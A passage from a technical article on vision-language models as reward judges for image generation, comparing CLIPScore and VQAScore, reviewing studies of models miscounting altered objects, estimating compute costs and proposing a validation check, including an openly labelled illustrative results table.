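People pass both Winoground tests on 85.5% of items, so VQAScore is still far behind them. But it does nearly as well on the image test as on the text test, which suggests that image offsets affect it much less than they affect CLIPScore. CLIP-FlanT5 also takes its visual information from a CLIP encoder, so some of CLIPScore's failures must come from reducing the picture and the text to one vector each, rather than from what the encoder misses.

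The DrawBench comparison may exaggerate CLIPScore's weakness. It uses the AUC, which seems to pool images for different prompts. If so, CLIPScore's result also suffers from prompt offsets, the differences in its typical score from one prompt to another, which would not affect a reward.

Asking one question about the whole prompt also worked better than asking several about its parts. With the same InstructBLIP model, VQAScore, which asks one question, passed both Winoground tests on 28.5% of items, compared with 14.5% for *TIFA*, which asks several. Splitting up a complex prompt can lose its meaning. For a prompt about two people, one related method asked "is the someone talking angrily?", which could refer to either person.

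*DEPICT* (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps VQAScore's probability as one part of the score and adds a measure of agreement between two sets of answers to generated yes-or-no questions. A model answers the questions once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, which specifies what a correct picture should show. For "a purple lemon", the answer from the prompt to "Is the lemon purple?" should be "yes", however unusual that is. The method still depends on the model judging the picture by what is in it and not by what lemons normally look like.

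### Familiar objects with an extra leg

Generative judges often miss unusual details in pictures of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on altered pictures such as a puma with a fifth leg and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. All five models identified the unaltered subjects and gave the right counts every time. On the test pictures, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, their accuracy at counting and similar tasks averaged 17%, and only 2% for animals with an extra leg.

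Yes-or-no questions are closer to VQAScore. The models were asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about a five-legged animal, and similar questions about the other subjects. They were right 25% of the time, so they usually said "yes" to a false description. Vo and colleagues recorded the answers but not the probability of "yes", which VQAScore uses. That probability might still be lower for a five-legged animal than for a four-legged one, in which case VQAScore would rank the two pictures correctly even though the model's answer was wrong.

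The information is often available inside the model. A linear classifier trained on the image encoders' output counted the legs correctly 95% of the time. Removing the backgrounds raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, and Vo and colleagues conclude that familiar surroundings lead the models to give the usual answer.

Newer models have the same weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The models chose among four counts, usually without extended reasoning.

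| | Ordinary picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The best open models did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B and 62.1% for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.6 Luna, the other commercial model tested, scored below both. These results don't measure progress since the study by Vo and colleagues, because the pictures and questions differ.

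On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors gave the object's usual count, so most were not random miscounts. The models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). Attempts to correct the bias had small effects. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. For four models that can reason before they answer, allowing up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

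Showing a model the original picture for comparison isn't enough either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 26.7% of counting questions correctly when it had both the original and the altered picture, 11.6 points more than with the altered picture alone.

Used as a reward, such a judge could score pictures too high or too low. If the prompt is "a dog", a generator that draws an extra leg by mistake may lose little reward. If the prompt is "a dog with five legs", a correct picture may get a low score because the judge counts four. CLIP's scores favour pictures that resemble those people usually caption with the prompt, whereas a generative judge may recognise a dog in any style and then default to the usual number of legs.

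### What a generative judge costs

CLIP can reuse stored vectors, but a judge like VQAScore has to run a large language model on each pair of image and question. It needs only the probability of one token, which takes far less computation than writing an explanation.

StruPO's training gives an idea of how much computation a generative judge would add. The training used 24,000 prompts with four edits each and three pictures per edit, or 288,000 pictures. The reinforcement learning took 100 GPU-hours, or 1.25 GPU-seconds per picture, including generation, scoring and updates. A generative judge that took half a second per picture would add 40 GPU-hours. One that wrote 16,384 tokens of reasoning about every picture, at an assumed 100 tokens per second, would add about 13,000 GPU-hours. Processing many pictures at once would reduce this considerably, but it would still be a lot of computation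 for a few points of accuracy.

Smaller judges can keep computation manageable, like the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Rodriguez and colleagues used for vector graphics. Another way to save computation is to let CLIP choose the most promising pictures and send only those to a larger judge. But CLIP may discard the charcoal wolf and keep the husky, and the larger judge can't correct that mistake because it never receives the wolf.

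### A check before use

Published benchmarks rarely match the styles and subjects of a particular project, so a judge is worth testing on a small set of the project's own images.

1. Choose about 100 prompts like those the system will receive. For each, collect a typical and an atypical picture that fit the prompt, and a typical and an atypical picture that narrowly miss it. For "a wolf", these could be a photograph and a charcoal drawing of a wolf, and a photograph and a charcoal drawing of a husky. If the system has to handle altered objects, include pairs that differ in a single part, as Alzahrani and colleagues did.
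2. Ask several people to rank the four pictures by how well they fit the prompt, with ties allowed and beauty left aside. Remove pictures whose subject people can't recognise.
3. Score every picture against the correct prompt and a near-miss such as "a husky". Leave words like "photo" and "drawing" out of both, unless the system's real prompts contain them.
4. Compare the judge's rankings with people's, separately for each combination of right and wrong pictures. Measure also how much lower the judge scores the atypical correct picture when people rank both correct pictures equally.
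5. Try to fool the judge. Write the prompt's words on a wrong picture, enlarge the main object, and rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning.

Like a high correlation, a high overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. With invented results for the fourth step:

| Comparison | Judge prefers the right picture |
|---|---|
| Typical right picture against typical wrong one | 96% |
| Atypical right picture against atypical wrong one | 94% |
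| Typical right picture against atypical wrong one | 98% |
| Atypical right picture against typical wrong one | 40% |

The average is 82%, but training on this judge would often favour a photograph of a husky over a drawing of a wolf. With 100 prompts, a share near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fault of this size. A baseline correction might fix the fault, and it can be tested on the same pictures before training.

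A judge that passes the check may still become unreliable, because training produces pictures unlike those in the collection. A second judge should therefore score a sample of the new pictures at regular intervals, without contributing to the reward or to the choice of which version to keep. It should work differently from the first, so a generative judge would suit a CLIP reward. Two generative judges may both report the usual number of legs on an altered object, so people need to inspect some of those pictures. If the reward keeps rising while the second judge's scores stall or fall, training should pause while people rank the newest pictures against earlier ones.
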